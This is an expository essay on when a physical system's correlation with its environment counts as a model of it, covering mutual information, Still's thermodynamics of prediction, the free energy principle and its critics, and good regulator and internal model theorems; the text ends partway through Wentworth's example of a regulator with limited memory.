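# When Does a Physical System's Correlation with Its Environment Count as a Model of It?

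## Carrying information and representing

A physical system correlates with its environment when the state of one gives some clue to the state of the other. Footprints correlate with walkers, and sunburn with afternoons outdoors. Representing requires more than correlation, because a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly, as a belief about the time of a train can be right or wrong. Several results in control theory, thermodynamics and the study of self-organisation seem to show that a system that regulates well, wastes little energy or simply persists must model its surroundings.

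The oldest of these results comes from control theory. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem about regulators, devices that hold some outcome steady against disturbance. They drew the corollary that a living brain must learn by forming a model of its environment, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) linked the energy a system wastes to what it remembers about its surroundings, and concluded that a system with such a memory "has to be predictive" to reach maximal efficiency. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) states this more strongly, saying that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a "compressed, predictive representation of environmental dynamics".

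Similar claims come from work on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical account of systems that stay distinct from their environment. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) gives conditions under which one can think of a physical system as having probabilistic beliefs about its environment. According to *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024), one can describe a variety of persistent entities this way.

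Critics answer that all this is only correlation, which is common. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, point out that even a purely reactive system has internal states that correlate with its environment. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that the content of a representation clearly differs from the correlations it enters into. Even philosophers who think that natural science can explain representation accept that correlation is not enough. When the philosophers Dan Hutto and Erik Myin argued that covariance does not constitute content, Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replied that the satisfactory theories never relied on covariance alone.

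Some of the disagreement is about words. Conant and Ashby conceded that "model" has no single definition and that one could make almost any title like theirs true by adjusting the definitions. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* says in a footnote that it uses "belief" in a statistical sense, which need not be the philosopher's sense of a state with truth conditions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) concede more to critics in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Under their theorem, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the observer imposes the model from outside, and the model might be trivial. If "model" means only statistical dependence of a certain form, critics have little to dispute. The disagreement is substantive when somebody infers from a theorem that the system could be mistaken about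 the world, or that one can explain its behaviour by what it takes the world to be like.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory has an exact measure of the dependence at issue. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference,

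I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

or the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

Take a fair bit X, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a copy Y that comes out wrong one time in ten. Someone who sees Y = 1 should give X = 1 a probability of 0.9. The uncertainty left over is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, which is 0.137 + 0.332, or 0.469 bits. The copy therefore shares 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits with the original. (A 10% error rate destroys nearly half the information, which is more than most people would guess.)

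Now suppose the copying device inverts the bit before copying it, with the same 10% error rate. Someone who sees Y = 1 should now give X = 0 a probability of 0.9. The two probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty and the mutual information are unchanged.

| Copy of a fair bit | Agrees with the original | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10% error | 90% of the time | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
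| Inverted, then 10% error | 10% of the time | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Unrelated coin toss | 50% of the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Taken at face value, the plain copy is nearly always right and the inverted copy nearly always wrong, yet both have the same mutual information with the original. This is appropriate for a theory of communication, the purpose for which Claude Shannon devised the measure in 1948, because a receiver who knows about the inversion can flip every bit back and lose nothing. Relabelling the states never changes the mutual information, but it can change whether a copy is right, because that depends on which state of the copy is supposed to go with which state of the original, and the probabilities alone don't determine this.

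*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation. It gives the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and, at least at first, reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But their internal states depend on the scene as strongly as they would without the glasses, so anyone who equates representation with information has no grounds for calling the mistake a misrepresentation.

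### Why correlation is cheap

Mutual information is also symmetric (I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)), so the original bit carries 0.531 bits about its copy, just as the copy does about the original. Baker and colleagues note that if carrying information were enough for representing, effects would represent their causes and causes their effects. For example, a green leaf would represent past sunlight, and the sunlight would represent the leaf.

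Almost everything carries information about something else. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are exactly independent, so any dependence between them, however weak, makes it positive. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and a faded curtain carries information about which way the window faces. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes carrying information a condition in its definition of representation, and any amount above zero satisfies that condition.

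Shea narrows the notion to correlations that an organism could rely on, which have to hold throughout some region for a single underlying reason. In his example, a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of a plant toxin. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck, because no common reason links the two correlations. Shea still calls the narrowed notion extremely liberal. His example also shows that a correlation holds across a population of cases. A single reading has no mutual information with anything until someone specifies the range of situations over which to take the probabilities.

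A further difficulty is that any one state correlates with many things. Suppose a heater is on half the time, the air in the room is warm or cool to match it nine times in ten, and a thermometer matches the air nine times in ten, with independent errors. The thermometer shares 0.531 bits of information with the air. It agrees with the heater in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so it shares 0.320 bits with the heater. It shares more than either amount with the expansion of its own mercury. If a state represented whatever it correlates with most strongly, the thermometer would therefore represent its mercury. Shea raises the same difficulty for brains, where a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states. A weak correlation may also matter more to an animal than a strong one. For example, a signal that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is nearby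 is worth acting on, because an animal that ignores it may be eaten.

Marstaller and colleagues measure representation as the information that a system's internal states share with the environment beyond what its sensors hold at that moment. This excludes a camera, because its sensors fully determine its internal states. They tested the measure on simulated agents whose retinas had a blind spot in the middle, and found that it rose as the agents evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The measure is a sensible way to separate memory from reaction, but because it consists of entropies, it has the same problem with the inverted copy. An agent that remembers which way a block was moving would score the same as one whose memory has left and right swapped. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations in their sense can misrepresent, and perhaps they can, but the score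 does not identify when they do.

Conversely, some representations carry no information about what they represent. Chemists once had models of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, but nothing correlates with a substance that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses an example from the philosophers Callender and Cohen, in which a diner announces that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar. They hold that the announcement is enough to make the salt shaker represent Madagascar. Other philosophers doubt this, partly because nobody could learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker.

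### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

The fuel gauge in a car is a better example. Its needle points a quarter of the way up the dial, and the driver concludes that the tank is a quarter full. The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, here the position of the needle. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, here that the tank is a quarter full. The content determines the condition under which the representation is accurate, which Egan calls a satisfaction condition in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. If the float sticks and the needle stays at a quarter while the tank runs dry, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level, because the needle's position still has the content that the tank is a quarter full when that is false.

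A representation's vehicle and content can vary separately. A digital fuel gauge and one with a needle can have the same content, while a small cross can mark a church on one map and buried treasure on another. Vehicle and content also have different properties, so the needle can be orange without the petrol being orange. A representation has its effects through its vehicle. Egan illustrates this with an adding machine in which two physical states cause a third. One mapping takes these physical states to numerals, and another takes the numerals to numbers. For example, the states that map to 2 and 3 cause the state that maps to 5. The causes are physical, such as voltages or the movement of cogs, and only the second mapping relates them to numbers.

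Forty-two rings make it very probable that a tree is 42 years old, so a forester can use them to estimate its age. But rings, like smoke, have only what philosophers, following Paul Grice, call natural meaning, which Egan distinguishes from representation that can be in error. A tree may fail to form a ring during a severe drought. A forester who then counts 41 rings has a false belief about the tree's age, but the rings don't misrepresent it, because the tree doesn't have the function of recording its age.

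The gauge differs from the tree because an engineer designed it to show the fuel level and drivers read it that way. A map likewise gets its content from the people who make and use it. This kind of explanation doesn't help show how a bacterium or a brain could represent anything. If a brain state got its content from someone's interpretation, the interpreter's own states would need content too, which would require another interpreter, and so on without end. Shea concludes that some representations must have content that does not derive from other representations, and he tries to explain that content without appealing to meaning, minds or norms.

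### Four tests for a theory of representation

Philosophers have proposed several lists of requirements for such an explanation. Four requirements recur in these lists or underlie them, and correlation alone has trouble meeting any of the four.

*Direction.* A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Nelson Goodman, says that any account of representation should identify the source of this asymmetry. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot be the source. Resemblance cannot be the source either, as Egan observes, because if a map is similar to a town, the town is similar to the map.

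An inaccurate representation is still a representation, so a theory of representation must allow for error. A theory can easily break this rule unintentionally. Suppose it held that a gauge represents the fuel level only when its needle matches the level. A gauge stuck at the wrong level would then represent nothing, so it could not misrepresent the level.

A state that represents must represent something in particular. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and Baker and colleagues list three things that such a neuron carries information about: an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of visual texture. A shadow can create an edge in the image where there is no boundary between objects, so whether the neuron is in error when it fires at a shadow depends on which of these it represents. Egan accordingly treats determinate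 content and the possibility of error as bound together. It is less clear how specific the content must be. Shea says that a theory on which every state represents everything the system interacts with would be hopeless, but he accepts some indeterminacy in simple cases. He describes a toy device that rolls along a line to a charging point, and sees no fact that settles whether one of its states represents the location of a power source or the location of something worth reaching.

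Calling a state a representation should explain something that describing the state without its content would not. For example, cells firing in a rat's hippocampus help it find its way to food. In Shea's account, if the firing misrepresents where the rat is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction, and the misrepresentation explains why it fails to reach the food. William Ramsey, whose conditions Egan reports, similarly requires that a state's content be relevant to what the state causes. He warns that a state that merely passes a cause along, like a relay, lacks whatever made representation interesting.

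Egan doubts that content is part of the mechanism. On her view, a full account of the computation and of what its states reliably covary with already explains why an animal succeeds or fails. Researchers add content as a gloss to connect that account with the ability they set out to explain, and they choose the content to suit their question. Someone studying how a frog lives in its pond may say that a state in its visual system represents a fly, while someone studying how the frog's eye works may say that the same state represents a small dark moving thing. If Egan is right, researchers cannot determine which content is correct by examining the frog alone.

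## What the thermodynamic results prove

The heat a molecule gives off doesn't depend on what anyone takes the molecule to represent, so thermodynamics is a promising place to look for a link between physical systems and models that needs no interpreter. Susanne Still and colleagues found such a link when they proved that part of the energy a system wastes is proportional to the information its state holds about the present environment that doesn't help predict what the environment will do next.

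### From wasted work to nonpredictive information

Picture a molecule in warm water, which acts as a heat bath at a fixed temperature T. The molecule's state at step t is sₜ. An outside signal xₜ, such as a magnetic field or the concentration of a chemical, acts on it, and the molecule's energy E(s, x) depends on both. Molecule and water start in equilibrium. In each round, the signal first changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ while the molecule stays as it is. The change in energy is the work that the signal does on the molecule:

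W = E(sₜ, xₜ₊₁) − E(sₜ, xₜ).

The signal then stays fixed while the molecule settles into a new state and exchanges heat with the water. The probability of each new state depends only on the old state and the current signal. The signal can follow any random process that the molecule does not affect.

Some of this work is recoverable. Free energy measures how much work one could still get out of a system, and for a system away from equilibrium it is

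F = ⟨E⟩ − k_BT · H(s|x).

Here ⟨E⟩ is the average energy, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and the entropy is in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The entropy is conditional on the signal because someone who knows the signal can extract more work from a molecule whose state it reveals. The dissipated work is the average work done minus the rise in free energy.

While the signal changes, the molecule does not move, so its average energy rises by exactly the average work. The energies cancel, which leaves

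⟨W_diss⟩ = k_BT [H(sₜ|xₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ|xₜ)].

Each conditional entropy equals H(sₜ) minus a mutual information. H(sₜ) is the same in both, so it cancels too:

⟨W_diss⟩ / k_BT = I(sₜ; xₜ) − I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁).

Still and colleagues call the state's information about the present signal its memory, and its information about the next signal its predictive power. Memory minus predictive power is the nonpredictive information, which they also call "useless nostalgia." The final equation doesn't depend on how the molecule is built, so it applies to many systems.

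Settling also wastes energy, so over a whole run the total nonpredictive information is only a lower bound on the total dissipation. This bound lets Still and colleagues tighten Landauer's principle, the rule that erasing one bit releases at least 0.693 k_BT of heat. A device with nonpredictive information has to release a corresponding amount of heat beyond that minimum, so a device can approach Landauer's limit only if its memory is fully predictive.

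### A spin in a reversing field

Take a signal that is a fair bit and flips with probability 0.2 at each step, and a system that matches the present signal nine times in ten. Its memory is 0.531 bits, as for the noisy copy in the previous section. It matches the next signal in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, which leaves 0.827 bits of uncertainty and gives a predictive power of 0.173 bits. The nonpredictive information is 0.358 bits, or 0.248 nats, so each change of the signal wastes 0.248 k_BT on average. At room temperature that is about 6 thousandths of an electronvolt. (Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, frees about 80 times as much.)

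For example, the system can be a magnetic spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down in a field that also points up or down. The spin has less energy when it is aligned with the field. If the energy gap is 2.197 k_BT, a spin that has time to settle is aligned nine times in ten. The energies alone are then enough to check the result. The field reverses in a fifth of the steps. Nine times in ten, the spin is aligned before the reversal, which then does 2.197 k_BT of work on it. One time in ten, the spin is misaligned and gives back the same amount. The average work is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.197 = 0.352 k_BT per step, and in the long run the spin loses all of it as heat. Of this, 0.248 k_BT corresponds to the nonpredictive information and 0.104 k_BT is the loss in settling.

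Changing how often the field reverses gives a range of cases. The last three columns are in units of k_BT per step.

| Field and spin | Memory | Predictive power | Lost as the field changes | Lost in settling | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverses | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses in 20% of steps | 0.531 bits | 0.173 bits | 0.248 | 0.104 | 0.352 |
| Reverses in 50% of steps | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 |
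| Reverses at every step | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 | 1.758 | 1.758 |
| Reverses in 20% of steps, spin shielded from it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the field reverses at every step, the spin usually points the wrong way for the next field. Its memory is still fully predictive, because inverting a variable doesn't change its mutual information with another. The spin also wastes more energy than in any other row, since each reversal stores energy in it that is then lost as heat. This is consistent with the theorem, under which full prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a system with memory to reach maximal efficiency.

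The spin has a model of its environment in Still and colleagues' sense. They say that the dynamics compute an implicit model, which contains the probabilities of the next signal given the present state. If the field reverses in 20% of steps and the spin points up, there is a 74% chance that the field will point up next. Nothing in the spin stores this figure. If the field began to reverse half the time, the figure would drop to 50% at once, before anything had happened to the spin. The implicit model is a fact about the spin and the field's behavior together, and someone who knows both can work it out.

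### The premise about memory

Kai Ueltzhöffer, in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, infers from the bound that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a predictive representation of its environment. The shielded spin is a counterexample, since it wastes no energy but encodes nothing about its environment. A system can avoid storing nonpredictive information by predicting well, but it is usually easier to store no information at all.

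Still and colleagues do state the premise that rules this out. Many biological functions, they argue, require some correspondence between a system and its environment, so the systems that carry them out must have some memory. With this premise the argument goes through:

1. A system dissipates at least as much as its nonpredictive information.
2. A system near maximal efficiency therefore has almost no nonpredictive information.
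3. The system must keep a substantial memory of its environment to do its job.
4. So most of its memory must be predictive.

The third premise comes from biology or engineering, because jobs aren't part of the theorem. It is plausible for Still and colleagues' examples, such as kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. But it doesn't follow from efficiency and has to be argued case by case. Still and colleagues say explicitly that the result favours maximal predictive power at a given level of memory, but doesn't determine that level.

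Most of Ueltzhöffer's paper addresses another gap, which is why anything should be efficient when the second law of thermodynamics might be expected to favour waste. The law favours structures such as flames and convection cells because they open channels through which energy can dissipate. Ueltzhöffer argues that such a structure must draw the work that maintains it from the flow it channels. Where the flow supplies barely more work than that, only an efficient structure can last, and the second law still favours it over no structure. Structures can also draw on the energy differences that other structures create, as life on Earth draws on the difference between sunlight and a cold night sky. Each further layer has less energy to draw on and may need as much work as the one before, so the pressure towards efficiency probably grows.

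This is a reasonable account of why efficiency might matter more to organisms than to stars. The paper offers it as an argument and proposes simulations to test it. Among other conditions, the simulations require an energy source that varies over time in such a way that knowing the variation helps a structure tap it. A structure that keeps no memory will do badly under that condition, so the condition reintroduces the premise that the shorter argument left out.

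The results also assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, but a swimming bacterium changes which chemicals it meets next. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) deals with agents that act, and counts an agent as maximally predictive when its memory holds everything in its past actions and percepts that bears on its current percept. Formally, given the memory, the past shares no further information with that percept. This definition fits animals better, but it is still a condition on probabilities, so relabelling the memory's states doesn't change whether an agent meets it.

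The theorem also treats all bits alike. A cell that retains a bit about where its food will be has the same predictive power as one that retains a bit about an irrelevant vibration, if both bits last equally well. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that the thermodynamic literature as a whole does not specify what makes one learned distinction relevant and another irrelevant. It looks for the answer partly in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's idea that information is semantic when a system needs it to go on existing.

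### The free energy principle's mapping

The free energy principle leads to a similar claim, but it starts from persistence instead of efficiency. It divides the world into a thing's internal states μ, the external states η, and the states b of the boundary between them. The boundary has to be what Judea Pearl called a Markov blanket, which means that once b is known, μ carries no further information about η. The principle also assumes a steady state, in which the states may change but their probabilities do not.

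Each boundary state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. Pairing the two gives a function σ from internal states to external ones, provided that boundary states with the same most likely internal state also have the same most likely external state. Suppose that when a hut's wall is at 10°C, the air is most likely at 15°C inside and 5°C outside, and that when the wall is at 14°C, the air is most likely at 17°C inside and 11°C outside. Then σ maps 15°C to 5°C and 17°C to 11°C. If the wall is a Markov blanket, one can read the indoor air at 17°C as encoding the estimate that it is 11°C outside.

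Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, go from this mapping to inference. They treat each internal state as fixing a bell-shaped distribution q over external states, centred on σ(μ). They then define the variational free energy, a statistical quantity distinct from the thermodynamic free energy above:

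variational free energy = D(q ‖ p(η|b)) − ln p(μ, b).

D measures how far q is from the true distribution of external states given the boundary, and is zero when the two are equal. The other term, the surprisal, is higher for less probable states. At steady state, internal states tend to drift back towards probable ones, which lowers the surprisal. Near the most likely state D vanishes, so the same drift lowers the variational free energy. Lowering variational free energy is a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference, so one can describe the drift as the system inferring the state of its environment.

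### The deflationary charge

Critics accept much of this mathematics and deny that it shows anything about representation. Their arguments combine into the following charge.

1. The mapping exists for anything that has a Markov blanket and a steady state, apart from technical exceptions.
2. Many things that represent nothing meet these conditions.
3. If things that represent nothing have a property, having it is not enough for representing.
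4. So having the mapping is not enough for representing.
5. The blanket and the mapping belong to a scientist's description of a system. Concluding that the system itself has a model takes a further premise, which the mathematics doesn't supply.

Both sides accept the first premise. Ramstead and colleagues say the principle applies to anything one can draw a Markov blanket around, and they present this as a merit.

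*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) supports the second. The principle equates staying alive with keeping a stable distribution over states, and a pendulum that returns to rest after a push is stable too. Nave concludes that a defender can either treat talk of goals and inference as a convenience or accept a "mathematically-motivated animism" on which pendulums also have goals and make inferences. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave argues that the principle applies to any stable inanimate system. Nave uses this to object to the principle as an account of purpose in living things, but it counts equally against inferring representation from the principle. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues cite a worked case in which a steam engine and the spinning governor that controls its speed perform inference in the principle's sense.

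Bruineberg and colleagues argue for the fifth premise at length. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistician's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its environment. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make spinal neurons fire, and the neurons make the leg kick. If the modeller chooses the brain's command as the internal state, its Markov blanket includes the doctor's hammer, because the hammer and the command share an effect. If the modeller chooses the spinal neurons instead, the brain's command becomes part of their Markov blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues find it wildly implausible that the spinal neurons then infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer.

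Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in a 2013 simulation in which Friston let particles interact and then located a Markov blanket around some of them. The procedure counted only electrochemical influences, ignoring the mechanical forces in the same simulation, and took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states. Different choices could have put the boundary elsewhere. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders can keep the innocuous statistical notion of a blanket or add metaphysical premises to it, but that any metaphysical conclusions would then depend on the added premises.

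van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, draws the related distinction between models that scientists use to gain knowledge and models that organisms implement to find their way about. van Es argues for treating the models of the free energy principle as scientists' instruments. Andrews separates the principle, as a language for building models, from the particular models that researchers build in it. On either view a successful description of an organism as inferring is a success for the scientist, and whether the organism infers anything remains open.

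### How defenders reply

Some defenders reject the second premise because they think the indoor air and the pendulum do represent, in a thin sense. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston say that everything coupled to another thing holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense", meaning that the state of one estimates the parameters of a probability distribution over the states of the other. They count any system that can be modelled as estimating something as a representation of that thing. They also accept that the relation runs both ways, so on their view the environment models the organism too, and the air outside the hut models the air inside.

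They mainly respond to the accusation that they mistake the map for the territory, that is, a scientist's model for the system it describes. They distinguish the generative model, which is the scientist's map, from the distribution q. The generative model is a probability distribution over all the states (internal, external and boundary), while q covers only external states and is what the internal states encode, or appear to encode. The principle is then a map of a part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map. The related paper of February 2025 is more careful. It denies that the principle assumes a generative model in the brain, and grants that assuming one would arguably commit this fallacy. It calls inference a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object itself may or may not entertain.

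This answers the charge of confusion well, but it also concedes most of the critics' case. On this account, the generative model, which describes how causes in the environment produce what the organism senses, belongs to the scientist. The organism's states can still be interpreted as if they were estimates, but so can the states of any object coupled to its environment. Because this interpretation fits the air in a hut as well as a human brain, it cannot by itself explain what a brain does that air doesn't.

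Ramstead and colleagues also reply to those who find the principle unremarkable by arguing that it is equivalent to the principle of maximum entropy, a statistical method for choosing the least biased distribution that fits what one knows. If so, a description in terms of inference is the best available given the modeller's knowledge. They add that nobody can falsify the principle, any more than calculus, and that only specific models built with it can be wrong. These are reasons for scientists to use the method, but they have no bearing on whether the systems under study have models of their own.

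In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston argues that "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence, which is open to several interpretations, and isn't an admission of falsehood. Astronomers treat the moon as a featureless sphere when they calculate its path, and Friston says this description is exact at that scale. Neural activity can likewise be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale. But someone who wants to land on the moon needs to know about its craters, as Friston also says. Just as the exact description of the moon's path doesn't settle whether the moon is smooth, an exact description of neural activity as inference doesn't settle whether the brain has states that it uses as estimates and that can mislead it.

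Other defenders try to narrow the class of systems to which the strong reading applies, and Nave's thesis discusses two such attempts. In the first, Friston suggests that living things are special because their states keep circulating instead of settling at a point. Nave replies that orbiting planets and the water cycle circulate too, and cites technical work by Biehl, Aguilera and others suggesting that this kind of circulation conflicts with the patterns of influence that the boundary requires. In the second, Friston, Wiese and Hobson hold that some systems can merely be described as inferring, while systems complex enough to weigh future and counterfactual events genuinely infer. This is more promising, since a pendulum doesn't weigh alternatives. But it separates the brain from the pendulum by adding a requirement of complexity, which is the kind of further premise the critics asked for.

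The most ambitious reply is that the principle can supply content. Ramstead, Friston and Inês Hipólito asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether it is a formal theory of semantics, and Ramstead and colleagues rely on that paper for their deflated account of representation. The mapping does provide a rule for assigning contents, since each internal state can stand for the distribution over external states that it fixes. This rule improves on mutual information because it settles which internal state goes with which external state. It also allows for mistakes. If the indoor air is briefly at 17°C while the wall is at 10°C, the air's state corresponds to an outdoor temperature of 11°C when the most likely one is 5°C, and D is greater than zero.

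The rule is problematic because it assigns contents based on the system's own typical behaviour. Ramstead and colleagues stipulate that D vanishes at the most likely state and call it a tautology that the two distributions should agree there. A system can therefore be wrong occasionally but not usually. For example, a fuel gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high counts as accurate. When its needle points to half, the tank is most likely a quarter full, so under the mapping that position means a quarter of a tank. If the needle sticks briefly while the fuel drops, that counts as an error. The constant misreading that leaves the driver without petrol does not, because the mapping doesn't depend on the numbers on the dial or on what the engineer built the gauge to do.

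## Theorems that good regulators are models

Results about regulators start with a standard of success, which the results about persistence lack. A thermostat, unlike the air in a hut, has a job, and it fails if it lets the room freeze. Researchers often cite the regulator results as proof that success requires a model. For example, *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) quotes psychologists who cite Conant and Ashby to show that the brain needs an internal model, by which they mean something that can simulate possible futures. The theorems use weaker definitions of "model", and several of these apply to objects that nobody would say have a model.

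### A function of the system's state

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator whose action R can depend on S, and an outcome Z that S and R determine together. They call regulation successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Suppose days are either cold or mild and a heater has two settings. On a cold day, the high setting brings the room to 20°C and the low setting to 15°C. On a mild day, the low setting brings it to 20°C and the high setting to 25°C. A regulator that chooses high on cold days and low on mild days always gets 20°C, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.

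Suppose the regulator sometimes chooses high and sometimes low on cold days, so that some cold days end at 20°C and others at 15°C. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. A regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Such a regulator might still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, for example if the heater had two buttons for the high setting. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R is a function of S, which is all they mean by calling the regulator a model.

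The theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge. Thobani adds that a noiseless regulator could be harder to build than a noisy one. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a heater that kept the room at 40°C every day would count as successful.

A more serious problem is that a constant is also a function. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, the putter is then a model of the hole's location, although it shares no information with it. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish even a correlation, so critics who object that such theorems establish only correlation concede too much in this case.

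### Copying the environment's dynamics

Control theorists later proved a family of more demanding results, known as the internal model principle. For example, when a device perfectly cancels a steady hum, its microphone picks up nothing, but it still has to produce the cancelling sound. It must therefore contain something that oscillates at the frequency of the hum. As Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the principle is strongest for linear systems, where perfect regulation requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

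Thobani examines a general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, which divides the world into an environment, a controller and the thing to be controlled. It makes four assumptions:

1. The environment's state determines the states of the other two parts.
2. The history of the controller's states reveals the state in which the environment started.
3. Regulation is eventually perfect.
4. While regulation is perfect, the controller is autonomous, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state.

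It follows that the map from environment states to controller states is injective, so different environment states always go with different controller states. The controller's state must therefore change whenever the environment's does. This rules out the putter, whose state stays constant while the environment varies.

These assumptions are strong. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that autonomy fails whenever a controller has to react to noise to stay within a margin of error. They also find it hard to justify assuming that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Their own definition of a model lets many states of the target share one state of the model, so a system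 with a single state models every autonomous system.

Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring satisfies Wonham's conditions. The environment's state is the height of the ground under the front wheel and how much that height is about to change. Thobani stipulates that the change halves at each step until it is below 0.1 and is zero after that, as in 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the map from the ground's states to the spring's states is injective. Because the ground's states follow a rule, the spring's states do too, which makes the spring autonomous in the required sense. Regulation is perfect once the bicycle is level.

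Yet the spring doesn't model the ground in any ordinary sense. Its states match the ground's only because the ground pushes on it, and it makes no use of the match. No one can run the spring ahead of the ground to predict the next bump. The rule that its states follow also comes from the ground, much as the spin's implicit model depended on the field in the previous section, so the same spring would follow a different rule on different ground.

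One could amend the principle to require that the environment stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave moves the rock permanently, up the beach if the wave is high and down to the seabed if it is low. The rock also gives off radiation in a pattern that serves as a clock. Its location records the first wave and its clock records the time since then, which together determine the height of the present wave. One can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups that match high and low waves exactly, even though the later waves have no effect on it.

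Thobani doubts that anyone could use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and sorting them would take an infinitely long list. A short rule might be enough in this example, since someone who can read the time from the rock only has to check whether the number of waves so far is even. But that person would then be making the prediction, because nothing in the rock applies the rule.

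According to Thobani, a genuine model makes predictions about its target that an agent can use to succeed at some task. Being able to run without input from the environment may matter too, though perhaps only to a degree. The requirement of use explains why the spring and the rock don't qualify. It also means that the internal model principle can't show that agents need genuine models, because it proves nothing about use. Thobani leaves a theorem about genuine models to future work.

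### When a regulator has to remember

John Wentworth had already tried to prove something stronger in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In Conant and Ashby's proof, the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so a device that just passes the state along would count as a model. Wentworth's regulator receives only clues about the state, so its best action depends only on the posterior, which is the probability of each possible state given those clues. The regulator therefore behaves as if it worked out the posterior first, but the proof doesn't show that it does so internally.

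Wentworth reaches that conclusion by adding a bottleneck. The regulator receives some data and keeps only a summary. Later data determine which decision it faces, and it must choose using only those data and the summary.

Suppose a hiker takes a weather reading and can keep only a short note about it. The four possible readings imply a 20%, 20%, 40% or 70% chance of rain. If the only later decision is whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance is above 50%, two possible notes are enough. But if somebody may later offer the hiker bets on rain at any odds, the hiker needs three, because a bet that is worth taking only if the chance is above 30% is good at 40% and bad at 20%. A fourth note is unnecessary, since the two 20% readings call for the same choice in every bet. The smallest adequate set of notes therefore has one note for each distinct probability of rain.

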